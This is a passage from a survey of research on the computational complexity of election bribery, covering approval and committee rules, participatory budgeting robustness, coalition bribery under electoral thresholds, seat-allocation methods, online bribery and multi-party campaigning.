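Under approval voting, the problems of adding and deleting approvals are again easy to solve. To unseat a candidate by deletions, the briber buys that candidate's cheapest approvals until k others are ahead. To do it by additions, the briber adds approvals to the k candidates who are cheapest to raise above the target. Kusek and colleagues showed that moving approvals is easy if every move costs 1 and NP-complete if prices differ. The same is true when the briber wants to elect p.

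Yang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Destructive Bribery in Approval-Based Multi-winner Voting*, studies a briber who wants to keep several candidates off the committee, for example all those whose politics they oppose. When the briber can add or delete single approvals, the problem remains easy under approval voting. It is NP-hard under satisfaction approval voting even with a single seat, and hard under Chamberlin–Courant and PAV even with a budget of zero. Under all of these rules, it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates.

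Researchers also use the term "margin of victory" for the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter a result. A very small margin can justify an audit, but it does not show that anyone altered the ballots, since honest elections can be close too.

### What one approval can change

When a result has a margin of one approval, changing one approval may replace a single committee member or all of them. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* measures the worst case for seven rules, the six above and one by Phragmén. Under Phragmén's rule, all voters receive imaginary money at the same constant rate. As soon as a candidate's supporters together hold one unit, they spend all their money and the candidate gets a seat.

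The most committee members that a single change to the ballots can replace is always either one or all k, depending on the rule. It is one under approval voting, and k under the greedy rules, Phragmén's rule, and exact Chamberlin–Courant and PAV. One small election proves most of this. Suppose there are three seats, candidates a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃, and nine voters who each approve a different pair of one a and one b. A tenth voter approves nobody. The three a's together represent all nine voters, as do the three b's, and a greedy rule that breaks ties in favour of the b's elects the b's. If the tenth voter approves a₁, the greedy rule picks a₁ first. One of each b's three supporters is then already represented, so a₂ and a₃ get the other two seats.

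Satisfaction approval voting is an odd case, because it adds up points and its winners are easy to find, yet one added approval can replace the whole committee. Suppose one voter approves three candidates and another approves three different ones. All six have a third of a point, so any three of them can win. If the first voter also approves one of the second voter's candidates, the first voter's original three drop to a quarter of a point, and the second voter's three become the only winning committee. Moving an approval from one candidate to another changes only those two scores, so it can replace at most one member.

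These examples are all built around exact ties. Judging an actual election requires finding the smallest number of changes that would alter its set of winning committees. This is easy for approval voting and satisfaction approval voting and NP-hard for the other five rules. Under approval voting, when the lowest-scoring winner is ahead of the highest-scoring loser, the number of approvals to add is the gap between their scores. That gap is 1 in the nine-voter election.

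That number does not measure how likely a random error is to change the result. The nine voters left out 19 possible approvals, and only the five for c would change the result. One extra approval added at random therefore changes it with probability 5/19, or about 26 per cent. For approval voting, a fast algorithm can compute such probabilities for any number of random additions or deletions. For satisfaction approval voting, the same calculation is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

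Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2022), in *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules*, tested random changes on artificial elections with 100 candidates, 100 voters and ten seats. They started with every voter approving the same 10 or 30 per cent of the candidates, then redrew each approval at random with a probability between 25 and 100 per cent, so voters were much more alike in some elections than in others. They made 200 elections for each setting, added or removed between 1 and 95 per cent of the possible approvals, and recomputed the committee. Approval voting, greedy PAV and Phragmén's rule behaved almost identically, while greedy Chamberlin–Courant behaved differently. Committees changed more easily when voters differed more, and when they approved 30 per cent of the candidates instead of 10. In further experiments with random changes, *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change*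 (2024) found the committees of both greedy rules fragile.

### Votes on city budgets

Real approval ballots are available from participatory budgeting, in which residents propose local projects and vote on which ones the city should fund. Each project has a cost, and the winners are limited by a budget instead of a number of seats. Most cities use a greedy rule that goes through the projects from most to least approved and funds each one that fits in the remaining budget.

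Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, took 460 participatory budgeting votes from Pabulib, a public collection. They redrew a small share of the approvals at random, keeping each ballot's expected length the same, and reran the voting rule. They did this 100 times at each noise level from 1 to 25 per cent and recorded the lowest level at which the result changed in at least half the runs. They used sampling because exact calculation is hard. Even with one voter, deciding whether a few changed approvals can get a project funded is NP-complete under the greedy rule, because a project can benefit when a cheap rival displaces an expensive one.

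The table gives the number of votes, out of 460, in which the result changed at or below a given noise level:

| Rule | 25 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, by approvals | 77 | 34 | 17 |
| Greedy, by approvals per unit of cost | 128 | 67 | 41 |
| Phragmén | 151 | 86 | 47 |
| Equal Shares | 187 | 121 | 75 |

Equal Shares divides the budget equally among voters as imaginary money. In each round, the largest group of supporters who can afford a project together buys it and splits the cost. Like Phragmén's rule, it aims to represent minorities. Both are less stable than the greedy rules because one approval also changes who has money left for later projects. Most results were still stable, and those that changed usually differed in one or two projects. On average, more than 95 per cent of funded projects kept their funding under every rule and noise level.

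Some results were very close. In a 2019 vote in Wrzeciono and Młociny, in Warsaw, randomly changing about 102 approvals (0.24 per cent of the total) altered the result more often than not. A project costing 185,472 złoty had 268 approvals but was not funded, because four projects with 269 to 274 approvals came before it and too little money was left. The greedy rule then funded cheaper projects with less support, including one that cost 80,700 złoty and had 209 approvals. If the expensive project had overtaken any of the four, the project with 209 approvals would almost certainly have lost its funding, even with the same support.

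Boehmer and colleagues distinguish fragile projects by how their chance of funding changes as the noise increases. For some it keeps falling, which suggests that they won by luck. For others it settles at about 50 per cent, and a city might treat these as tied with their rivals and fund them all. In a few cases it falls and then rises again, so these projects need individual study. The researchers suggest that in extreme cases a city could order an audit or repeat the vote.

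*Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, a second 2023 paper by Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, studies losing projects. Under rules like Equal Shares, it matters which voters a campaign wins over. In the paper's example, ten voters share a budget of 10, so each has 1 to spend. Four voters buy a project that costs 4, three others buy one that costs 3, and two more buy one that costs 2. The last voter is the only supporter of project e, which also costs 2. If the two voters who bought the other project costing 2 had also approved e, e would have won. Approvals from two of the first four voters would not have helped, because they would still have spent all their money on their own project.

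The researchers therefore computed how many more approvals a losing project would have needed to win if they came from the best possible voters, from random voters, or from the worst possible voters. Across 551 real elections with 3,639 losing projects, the numbers for the best and random voters were almost always close, but about a tenth of the projects would have needed almost twice as many approvals from the worst voters as from the best. Another measure is the share of a project's supporters who would have had to approve nothing else for it to win. This change alone could have made 1,605 of the losing projects win, so a campaign may gain a good deal by asking its supporters not to approve other projects.

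Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, measure how far a losing project is from winning by the number of rival projects that would have to be removed for it to win. This number is hard to compute under Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares, even if all projects cost the same. Under the greedy rule it is easy to compute unless the costs are very large numbers. Removing a rival can also make a winning project lose. Suppose the budget is 2, and the projects, from most to least approved, cost 1, 2 and 1. The greedy rule funds the first and the last. Without the first, it would fund the second, and the last would lose.

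Boehmer and colleagues showed what a report to losing proposers could look like, using a 2023 vote in the Polish town of Wieliczka, the first to use Equal Shares. There, 6,586 people voted on 64 environmental projects with a budget of one million złoty. Three of the losing projects needed quite different remedies:

| | Project 21 | Project 18 | Project 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in złoty | 100,000 | 51,000 | 16,500 |
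| Approvals | 496 | 163 | 140 |
| Extra voters needed who approve only this project | about 3 per cent | about 25 per cent | about 15 per cent |
| Price cut needed | 20 per cent | about 20 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Would it help if supporters approved nothing else? | yes, if under 10 per cent did | no, not even if all did | yes, about as much as for project 21 |

Project 21 nearly won and is probably worth proposing again with a slightly stronger campaign. Project 18 had so few supporters that they could not have paid for it even in the first round. Project 67 had almost enough supporters, but they had spent most of their money on more popular projects before its turn came.

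## 2020 to 2026: buying seats for a party or a coalition in parliament

In the committee problem of Bredereck and colleagues, the briber wants one named candidate elected. In most parliamentary elections, people vote for parties, which receive seats roughly in proportion to their votes. A briber in such an election wants more seats for a party, whoever fills them. Many countries have an entry threshold, a minimum share of the vote that a party needs to win any seats. It is 3.25 per cent in Israel, 4 per cent in Austria and 5 per cent in Poland. Votes for parties below the threshold do not affect how the seats are divided.

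Research on bribery in parliamentary elections began in 2016 with shift bribery for a single party. Work on the formulas that turn votes into whole seats followed in 2020. Since 2025, researchers have also studied a briber who wants seats for a coalition, because a party with many seats may still be left out of the government.

### Lifting a partner over the threshold

Barr, Aumann and Kraus (2025), in *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections*, give an example with 100 voters and three parties. X has 35 votes, Y has 15 and Z has 50. X and Y want to govern together, and the briber wants them to have at least half the seats. They already do if there is no electoral threshold, but with a threshold of 20 per cent, Y gets no seats and X has 35 of the 85 votes that count, or about 41 per cent.

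Suppose every voter charges 1 to switch to any party:

| Votes changed | X | Y | Z | Coalition's share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35 | 15 | 50 | 41 per cent |
| 4 from Z to Y | 35 | 19 | 46 | 43 per cent |
| 5 from Z to Y | 35 | 20 | 45 | 55 per cent |
| 7 from Z to X | 42 | 15 | 43 | 49 per cent |
| 8 from Z to X | 43 | 15 | 42 | 51 per cent |

Winning votes for X directly costs 8, while lifting Y over the threshold costs only 5, because the fifth vote bought for Y makes Y's other 19 votes count toward seats.

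Now suppose X's voters charge $1 each and Z's charge $2. The cheapest way to reach half the seats is to pay five of X's voters to vote for Y, which costs $5. That leaves X with 30 of the coalition's 50 votes, or 60 per cent. If the briber also wants X to have at least 61 per cent of the coalition's seats, the cheapest bribe moves three of X's voters and two of Z's to Y for $7. X then has 32 of the coalition's 52 votes.

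Barr and colleagues study two goals. Under the coalition goal, the coalition must reach a given share of the seats. Under the combined goal, a preferred party must also hold a given share of the coalition's seats.

### Which prices make the problem hard

Barr and colleagues let voters charge a flat fee or a price per swap. They also define coalition shift bribery, in which the briber pays voters to move any of the coalition's parties up their rankings, past parties outside the coalition. Coalition parties may pass each other too, but no outside party may move up past a coalition party. The price depends on how many pairs of parties change order and never falls as that number grows.

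Under plurality, a party's seats are proportional to its first places, and under Borda they are proportional to its Borda points. The results are the same for both goals:

| Rule | Flat fee | Price per swap | Coalition shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, no threshold | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Plurality, threshold | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Borda, no threshold | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
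| Borda, threshold | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Shift bribery under Borda is NP-hard when there is a single winner, because the briber has to make particular rivals lose points. When the briber is buying seats for a coalition, only the coalition's total score matters, because the number of points awarded is fixed. The coalition gains one point each time one of its parties passes a party outside it, whichever party that is, so the briber doesn't have to find a combination of shifts that takes enough points from each rival.

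The Borda rows are mainly of theoretical interest. In their 2026 paper on parliaments, Bredereck and colleagues note that a party that every voter ranks first would get few seats under Borda. With ten parties, it would get 9 of the 45 points on each ballot, and so only a fifth of the seats.

Under plurality without a threshold, the coalition goal is easy. For each opposing voter, the briber finds the cheapest way to put some coalition party first, then buys the cheapest voters until there are enough. A threshold makes this harder because the briber must also consider which coalition party each voter chooses, as votes spread over several small partners may all be lost. The difficulty comes from the coalition, since shift bribery for a single party stays easy under plurality even with a threshold.

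Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition Tactics*, prove the hardness of coalition shift bribery by reducing from a version of exact cover in which each set has four elements and each element is in three sets. The corners and faces of a cube are an example. Each of the six faces has four corners, three faces meet at each corner, and two opposite faces contain all eight corners once. The resulting election has 16 voters and a threshold of 25 per cent, or four votes:

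1. Each face becomes a coalition party. An outsider, o, starts with all 16 votes.
2. Each corner becomes a voter who ranks o first, then the three faces that meet there, then 24 filler parties, then the other faces.
3. Eight further voters rank o first, then the 24 fillers, then the faces.
4. Every voter charges 1 for each pair that changes order. The budget is 24, and the coalition needs half the seats.

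The other eight voters would charge at least 25 each, so they stay with o. The coalition therefore needs the votes of all eight corner voters, and all of those votes must count. The budget is large enough, because each corner voter charges at most 3 to put one of their own faces first. But a face can win votes only from its own four corners, and its votes count only if it gets all four. If the corner voters choose two opposite faces, the coalition has 8 of the 16 votes. If four choose the top face and the others choose side faces, no side face gets more than two votes, so the coalition has only 4 of the 12 votes that count.

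This hardness proof relies on there being many small coalition partners. With m parties, a briber can go through the 2ᵐ possible sets of parties that pass the threshold and, for each set, find the cheapest way to assign voters to parties by solving a network flow problem. Ten parties give 1,024 sets, so the computational hardness offers little protection in a typical parliament.

### First whom to pay, then how they vote

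With flat fees, plurality and a threshold, the problem is polynomial even for the combined goal. Both coalition papers use an algorithm that first decides which voters to buy and only afterwards how they will vote:

1. For each party, sort its voters by price and add up the cost of buying the cheapest one, two, three and so on.
2. Go through the opposition parties one at a time. For each number of voters bought and each number of opposition votes that still count, record the lowest cost. A party that falls below the threshold contributes no votes.
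3. Do the same for the preferred party's partners, but also keep track of d, the number of votes the briber will hand to them later.
4. Combine the two records. If the briber has bought ℓ voters and gives d votes to the partners, the other ℓ − d go to the preferred party. If d is larger than ℓ, the briber buys the missing votes from the preferred party's cheapest voters.
5. Check whether the preferred party passes the threshold, whether the coalition and the preferred party reach their targets, and whether the budget is enough.

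In the example with dollar prices, the algorithm finds the $7 bribe by setting d to 5, which brings Y to 20 votes, and buying two of Z's voters for $4. The briber buys the other three votes from X's voters for $3, which leaves X with 35 + 2 − 5 = 32 votes.

The method works because a flat fee covers any new vote, so the briber can buy votes first and decide later how to assign them. Under shift prices, the briber cannot postpone that decision, because a voter may charge 1 to put Y first and 3 to put X first.

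The last two steps go through up to about n⁴ combinations for n voters, or about 5 × 10²⁶ for the 4.8 million votes of Austria's 2019 election. A briber would have to count votes in blocks. Blocks of 1 per cent would reduce the number of combinations to about 100 million, but the results would be somewhat less accurate near the threshold.

### Whole seats

Both coalition papers treat seats as exact fractions, but in a small chamber rounding can decide whether a party is represented at all. Bredereck and colleagues study the methods that countries use to allocate whole seats. In their example, 2,052 people vote for five parties to fill six seats, and the threshold is 100 votes. Party A has 1,104 votes, B 363, C 355, D 178 and E 52, so E gets no seats.

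The D'Hondt method divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the highest results. Here the highest results are 1,104, 552, 368 and 276 for A, 363 for B and 355 for C. The Sainte-Laguë method divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on, which helps smaller parties. The largest-remainder method works out each party's exact share of the seats, which is 3.31 for A, 1.09 for B, 1.07 for C and 0.53 for D. Each party gets the whole number of seats in its share, and the seat left over goes to the party with the largest fraction. First-past-the-post gives every seat to the strongest party.

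| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest remainder | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-past-the-post | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The briber may change a given number of votes and wants a party to get at least a given number of seats. Bredereck and colleagues show that this problem can be solved in polynomial time under all four methods when there is a single district. The same is true if the briber wants to cap a party's seats, make a party the largest, or stop it from being the largest.

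To see how their algorithm works, suppose the briber wants a seat for D under D'Hondt and can change 79 votes. Moving all of them to D is always best, and gives D 257 votes. D then gets a seat if its rivals together have at most five results ahead of 257. They start with six, four from A and one each from B and C, so the briber must bring one of these below 257. Ties go to the party earlier in the alphabet, so this means taking 77 votes from A, 107 from B or 99 from C. Only the 77 from A is within the limit of 79, and the other two votes can come from any rival.

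If D gained only 78 votes, it would have 256 and A would have to lose 81, so 79 is the minimum. In larger elections, the algorithm goes through the rivals one at a time and records the fewest votes that those considered so far must lose to keep no more than a given number of seats ahead of D's.

### What a quarter of a per cent can buy

Bredereck and colleagues tested such campaigns on six national elections held under D'Hondt. In one experiment, the briber could change 0.25 per cent of the votes (about 12,000 in both Austria in 2019 and Israel in 2022) to help the strongest party. The researchers also varied the electoral threshold. At many thresholds the party gained at most one seat, as one would expect, but at some it gained 15 of 120 seats in Israel (12.5 per cent), 8 of 183 in Austria (4.4 per cent) and 5 of 150 in the Netherlands (3.3 per cent).

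These jumps mainly occurred where a party was just above the threshold, because the briber could push it out of parliament and free its seats. When the goal was to take seats from the strongest party, the best campaign instead lifted a small party from just below the threshold. Because a threshold helps a briber only if a party is close to it, the jumps in Austria came at thresholds such as 1.87 and 8.10 per cent, not at the actual 4 per cent.

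The optimal campaign also requires exact vote counts. Opinion polls are usually wrong by much more than 0.25 per cent, so a briber would struggle to plan it before polling day. Simple strategies, such as taking votes from the strongest rival or from all rivals in proportion, need less information. To win one more seat for the strongest Dutch party in 2023, they needed between 5 and 6.6 times as many votes as the optimal campaign, but on average across parties they needed 1 to 47 per cent more.

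With a threshold, a coalition can also gain seats without paying voters. Barr and colleagues show that a new opposition party can then raise the coalition's share. Suppose the threshold is 40 per cent, and two of five voters support the coalition while three support its opponent. If a new party attracts one of the three, it falls below the threshold and its vote is discarded, so the coalition's share rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Without a threshold, a new opposition party can never raise the coalition's share. Choosing which parties to encourage is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of new parties.

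As a remedy, Bredereck and colleagues propose a second-chance mode, in which a vote for a party below the threshold passes to the voter's favourite among the parties above it. In the example with X, Y and Z, the coalition would have half the seats without any bribe if Y's voters ranked X second. Finding the best campaign becomes NP-hard in this mode even with a single district, but it still takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of parties, as in bribery with a single winner. The stronger argument for the proposal is probably that it wastes fewer votes. More than 19 per cent of French votes in the 2019 European election had no effect because of the threshold.

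### Many districts

Some countries allocate seats separately in each district and add up the results. To reach a target number of seats in polynomial time, the briber can compute the cheapest way to win each possible number in each district, then combine the districts one at a time. However, Bredereck and colleagues proved that making a party the largest in parliament is NP-hard under all four methods, and W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of districts.

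For methods other than first-past-the-post, their NP-hardness proof starts from a network in which everyone knows exactly three others. The task is to choose k people so that every pair of acquaintances includes at least one of them. Each pair becomes a party, and each person becomes a district with three seats, which go to the three parties for that person's pairs. The preferred party, p, is three votes short of a seat in each of these districts. If the briber moves one vote from each of the three winning parties to p, all three lose their seats there, p gains one, and minor parties take the other two. Other districts, which the briber cannot affect, bring the starting totals to k seats for each pair's party and k − 1 for another rival.

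With a budget of 3k votes, p can win k seats, but it becomes the largest party only if every pair's party loses at least one seat. Suppose three hosts each know all three guests, and k is 3. Buying the seats in the three hosts' districts makes p the largest party, because every pair includes a host. Buying the seats in the districts of two hosts and one guest leaves two pairs' parties with three seats each, so they tie with p.

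More districts make this calculation harder, but the briber needs fewer votes. In a small district a few votes can decide the last seat, and with many districts the briber can pick the closest contests. Bredereck and colleagues also merged districts at random. When they cut the number of districts in Poland's 2023 election from 41 to 21, the briber needed 2.4 times as many votes per seat to bring the largest party to a majority, and 4.2 times as many per seat to take away half of its seats. Each figure is an average over only three random mergers. The effect was much smaller in Portugal, where going from 22 districts to 12 raised the number of votes needed to take away seats by 2 per cent.

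### Moving candidates instead of votes

A party that cannot change the votes or the district boundaries can still choose where its candidates stand. Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne (2026) call this "recampaigning" in *The Cost of Failure*, which was prompted by the redrawing of congressional districts in the United States. Without paying any voters, the party must assign each candidate on its list to a district where that candidate wins. In one version, each assignment has a price and the party has a budget.

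If the party's candidates must win their districts without ties, the problem is easy under any rule for which one can quickly check whether a candidate is the only winner. The party lists every pairing of a candidate with a district where that candidate would win alone, and a standard matching algorithm finds the cheapest way to assign candidates to districts.

If two candidates may tie as winners, the problem is NP-complete under plurality, even without prices. A candidate's chances then depend on who else the party sends to the same district. Suppose a district has five voters and a sitting member, c. Two voters rank a new candidate, a, first, two rank another new candidate, b, first, and all four rank c second. The fifth voter ranks c first. If the party sends only a, b's supporters vote for c, who wins by three votes to two. If it sends both, a and b tie with two votes each and c gets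 one. The party therefore has to match pairs of candidates with districts, and the hardness proof reduces from three-dimensional matching, the NP-complete problem of sorting items of three kinds into compatible triples.

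## Bribing in sequence, and bribers who answer one another

In most of the problems described so far, the briber knows every vote in advance, makes all the payments at once and has no rival. Each voter has a fixed price list, and paying one voter does not affect the others.

Real campaigns often break these assumptions. A head of department who meets colleagues one at a time to collect votes learns each colleague's vote only when they meet. A lobby may face a counter-offer from another lobby. A committee member may sell a vote cheaply if they expect the motion to pass without it. Computer scientists have mostly worked on the assumptions about information, timing and rivals, while economists have studied prices that depend on what other voters do.

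### Voters who come one at a time

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2019), in *The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections*, study a briber who knows in advance the order in which people will vote, their prices and their weights. The briber learns how each voter intends to vote only when that voter's turn comes, and must then either pay at once to replace the vote with any ballot or let it stand. The problem is "online" in the computer-science sense that the briber must act before seeing the rest of the input. The briber wants to guarantee success however the remaining voters intend to vote.

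Suppose a, b and p are tied on 10 Borda points each. Two voters are still to come, and the briber can buy only one of them. The first plans to rank a, b, p. If the briber pays for p, b, a instead, p leads b by 12 points to 11, but the last voter may then rank b, a, p, in which case b wins with 13. Paying for p, a, b can fail in the same way, with a winning. If the briber waits, a has 12 points, b has 11 and p has 10 after the first vote. The briber then pays the last voter to rank p, b, a, whatever that voter had planned, and all three candidates finish on 12.

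When all voters have the same price and weight, a briber who can afford k voters always does best to buy the last k. When prices differ, buying the cheapest voters may not be best, because a later voter may be worth more. In this example, the last voter is worth buying even at ten times the first voter's price.

The briber asks, "Is there a choice now such that, for every vote the next voter may have, there is a choice then such that, for every vote after that, … p wins?" A chess player looking for a forced win asks the same kind of question. Questions in NP have only one "there is", and problems generally seem to become harder as "there is" and "for every" alternate more often. The classes that allow a fixed number of alternations form the polynomial hierarchy. If the number can grow with the input, the problems belong to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial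 memory, however long it takes.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that online bribery is in PSPACE for every voting rule whose winners can be computed quickly, and that it is PSPACE-complete for some such rules. If the briber may buy at most a fixed number k of voters, 2k + 1 alternations are enough, however many people vote. The bound follows from treating the unseen votes as chosen by an opponent. The opponent can list in advance the votes to reveal as long as the briber pays nobody, and an opponent with a winning plan loses nothing by showing this list. The briber picks a voter on it and a new ballot for that voter, and the opponent then writes a new list for everyone who votes later. With k bribes there are k + 1 lists, for a total of 2k + 1 alternations.

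To prove that some rules really are this hard, they designed a voting rule that evaluates logical formulas:

1. One candidate's name spells out a formula whose variables come in blocks.
2. Each voter's ranking sets the variables in one block to true or false.
3. If the formula comes out true, every candidate wins. Otherwise nobody does.

The briber controls the blocks of the voters who take money. These blocks correspond to "there is", and the other blocks correspond to "for all". However, the briber might buy voters whose blocks are meant to be "for all". For example, "there is an x such that, for all y, x equals y" is false, but a briber who buys the second voter instead of the first can see x and then set y equal to it. The proof prevents this by adding an extra variable to every block and requiring the extra variables in the "there is" blocks to be true. A voter who has not taken money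 might set one of these to false, so the briber must buy exactly the voters who control the "there is" blocks.

Nobody would hold an election under such a rule. The theorem shows how much difficulty the online setting can add, but the results for familiar rules are much milder:

| Rule | Neither prices nor weights | Prices only | Weights only | Prices and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
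| Approval voting | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Borda, fixed number of candidates (three or more) | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Veto, three candidates | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Under approval voting, online bribery is easier than ordinary bribery, which is NP-complete because the briber has to find voters whose approvals fit together. The online briber must assume that every later voter left unbribed will approve all the unwelcome candidates and no others, and pays the other later voters to do the opposite. This makes the later voters interchangeable, so the briber doesn't need to find a combination that fits.

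Plurality works similarly. The briber has every bought voter vote for the strongest welcome candidate and assumes that every later voter left unbought will vote for the strongest unwelcome one. Suppose p, the strongest welcome candidate, has 40 votes, the strongest unwelcome candidate has 45, and 30 voters are still to come. The briber then has to buy 18 of them to win 58 to 57.

For Borda with a fixed number of candidates and no weights, the algorithm works backwards from the last voter. For every possible list of candidates' scores, it computes the smallest budget that guarantees success from that point on. With three candidates and 100 voters, there are at most about 40,000 lists at each stage, because two candidates' scores determine the third's.

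Under veto with weighted voters, the briber's goal determines whether the briber or the opponent faces the hard calculation, so checking whether a bribe is safe can be as hard as finding one. Suppose the briber likes a best, then b, then c. If only a is acceptable, the unbought voters all veto a, and the briber must divide the bought vetoes between b and c, which is a version of Partition. If b is also acceptable, the bought voters all veto c. The unbought voters, acting as the opponent, must then divide their vetoes so that a and b both end up with more than c. If c has 10 vetoes and the unbought voters have weights 3, 5, 6 and 8, they can do this because 5 + 6 and 3 + 8 both make 11. If c has 11 vetoes and the weights are 3, 5, 6 and 10, a and b would each need 12, but no group of these weights adds up to 12, so the bribe is safe.

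This model requires a guaranteed win, which is often more than a real briber needs. In the plurality example, if 20 of the last 30 voters support p anyway, p wins by 60 votes to 55 without any bribes. A briber with a decent opinion poll would not pay 18 of those voters. A "no" in this model means only that the briber cannot be certain of winning, so even the strongest hardness results have little bearing on a briber who would accept a 95 per cent chance.

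The model builds on one that Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2013) proposed in *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections*. In that earlier model, a fixed group of dishonest voters coordinates its ballots while the vote is under way. This is a special case of online bribery with prices, where members of the group charge nothing and everyone else charges more than the budget.

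### Campaigns that take turns

Koutecký and Talmon (2020), in *Multi-Party Campaigning*, replace the imaginary opponent of online bribery with actual rivals. Several bribers take turns changing the votes for a fixed number of rounds, followed by a single Borda election. Each briber has a budget for every turn, and swapping two neighbouring candidates in a vote costs 1. They ask whether the first briber has a strategy that makes p win whatever the others do.

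The analysis assumes the worst case, in which the other bribers care only about stopping p and may pool their money. Four rivals with a budget of 10 each are then equivalent to one rival with a budget of 40.

The rival moves last and undoing a swap also costs 1, so a rival with at least as much money per turn as p's briber can reverse every change and restore the original votes. Under these rules, p's briber can be sure of winning from behind only with a larger budget.

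In the five-voter election with one seat, the cheapest successful bribe costs 3 without a rival. It costs 4 if a rival can make one swap afterwards and a tie still counts as a win for p. With a budget of 3, p gets at most 8 points and the other three candidates share at least 22, so at least one of them has 8 or more. The rival moves that candidate up one place and p loses. With a budget of 4, the briber can move p to the top of v1's ranking and past c and a in v3's, which gives p 9 points and the others 7 each. One swap can close a gap by at most two points, so p at least ties for first place.

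In larger elections, Koutecký and Talmon write the question as a formula. They group voters by ranking and describe the electorate by the number of voters of each type. A move specifies how many voters of each type change to each other type. The formula for two rounds is:

- there is a move x₁ that p's briber can afford such that,
- for every move y₁ that the rival can afford,
- there is a move x₂ that p's briber can afford such that,
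- for every move y₂ that the rival can afford,
- p finishes with more Borda points than any other candidate.

Every condition in the formula is a sum. The cost of a move is the sum, over all pairs of types, of the number of voters who change from one type to the other times the number of swaps each change takes. The Borda scores are sums of the same kind. Such formulas belong to Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers using addition and comparison but never multiplies two unknowns. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any such statement is true.

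The procedure removes "there is" and "for all" one at a time, starting with the innermost. For example, the statement "there is a whole number x such that 2x = y and x is at least 3" is equivalent to "y is even and at least 6", which no longer mentions x. To remove a "for all", the procedure first rewrites it as "there is no exception". After the last removal, only conditions on the briber's first move remain, and any move that satisfies them starts a winning strategy. If several moves satisfy them, integer programming finds the cheapest.

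Koutecký and Talmon analysed a 1972 version of this procedure and proved that its running time grows steeply only with the length of the formula and the size of its coefficients, the numbers that multiply the unknowns. The number of voters and the budgets appear only as limits, such as the B in "at most B", and not as coefficients. The coefficients are numbers of swaps or Borda points, which are small when there are few candidates, and the length depends on the number of voter types and rounds. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable for the number of candidates and rounds together, even with millions of voters.

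This also explains the contrast with online bribery, where "there is" and "for all" may alternate as many times as there are voters. Here they alternate once per turn. The running time is still only a theoretical guarantee. Four candidates allow 24 rankings, so a single move takes 576 numbers to describe and three rounds take 3,456. Eliminating even one of these numbers can make the formula exponentially longer.

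The formula is easy to adapt, and this may matter more in practice than the running time. Koutecký and Talmon describe several variations:

- The briber has one budget for the whole campaign, or receives new donations after each round that depend on p's Borda score, as a campaign might after a good poll.
- A voter who has taken money stays loyal and never accepts another bribe. The formula then needs two versions of each type. Reversing the briber's moves no longer works, so moving first becomes an advantage.
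- Each voter goes with whichever briber offers more.
- The election fills a committee, and p must be a member, or the members together must be worth a certain amount to the briber.

They also relax the assumption that rivals care only about stopping p. A rival who wants another candidate to win can rule out moves that shrink that candidate's lead, which gives p's briber more options. But a rival may accept a loss now for a gain later, so in another version each briber looks a fixed number of rounds ahead.

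The problem's complexity is unknown when the number of rounds is not fixed. Koutecký and Talmon conjecture that it stays tractable with few candidates if the budgets are the same in every round, and becomes NP-hard if they vary. All this concerns a single vote at the end of a campaign, not a series of separate elections.

### Bribes that spread through a network

Voters also influence each other. In the same framework, Koutecký and Talmon let opinions spread after each bribe, with voters adjusting their rankings to those of the people around them. This adds a fixed number of steps to the formula for each turn. The method works for processes that treat all voters of one type alike, so it is practical only if the network has a simple structure. If every voter has a different set of friends, there are as many types as voters.

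*Shift Bribery over Social Networks* deals with individual friendships. If the briber moves p up s places in one voter's ranking, p also moves up in the ranking of each person that voter influences, by s times the strength of the link. The effect reaches only direct neighbours.

With two candidates and unit prices, shift bribery only requires counting how many more voters p needs. When the voters are linked in a network, the problem is NP-complete. The proof starts from the dominating set problem, as the proof for lobbying did. Each of the q points in a network becomes a voter, and another q − 1 voters have no links. All 2q − 1 voters prefer the rival, so p must win over q of them. With a budget of k, the briber can win exactly when k of the original points together link directly to all the others.

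If p needs five of the nine votes and the network is a ring of five points, as in the lobbying example, buying voters 1 and 3 again covers the whole ring, and p wins. Without the network, the briber would have to buy five voters.

If everyone influences everyone else with strength 1, the problem becomes easy again. Each place the briber buys for p from any voter moves p up one place in every ranking, so the briber spends the whole budget on the voter who charges least. Suppose p needs more than half of the first places in the five-voter election. Without influence, the briber has to pay 4 to move p to the top for both v1 and v4. With full influence, the briber pays 2 to move p up two places in v1's ranking, which also puts p first for v4.

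When voters form separate groups whose members all influence one another, the briber pays the cheapest member of each chosen group. Choosing the groups is a knapsack problem, which is easy to solve for small budgets. These results depend on the strong assumption that a link of strength 1 passes on the full effect of a bribe. A voter whose friend now favours p will probably move less far towards p than the friend did.

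### Buying more votes than a majority

A rival who can make counter-offers also affects how much a briber should pay each voter. Under fixed prices, a lobby that needs four of seven votes buys the cheapest four. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, showed that buying more than a bare majority may be cheaper if another lobby can respond.

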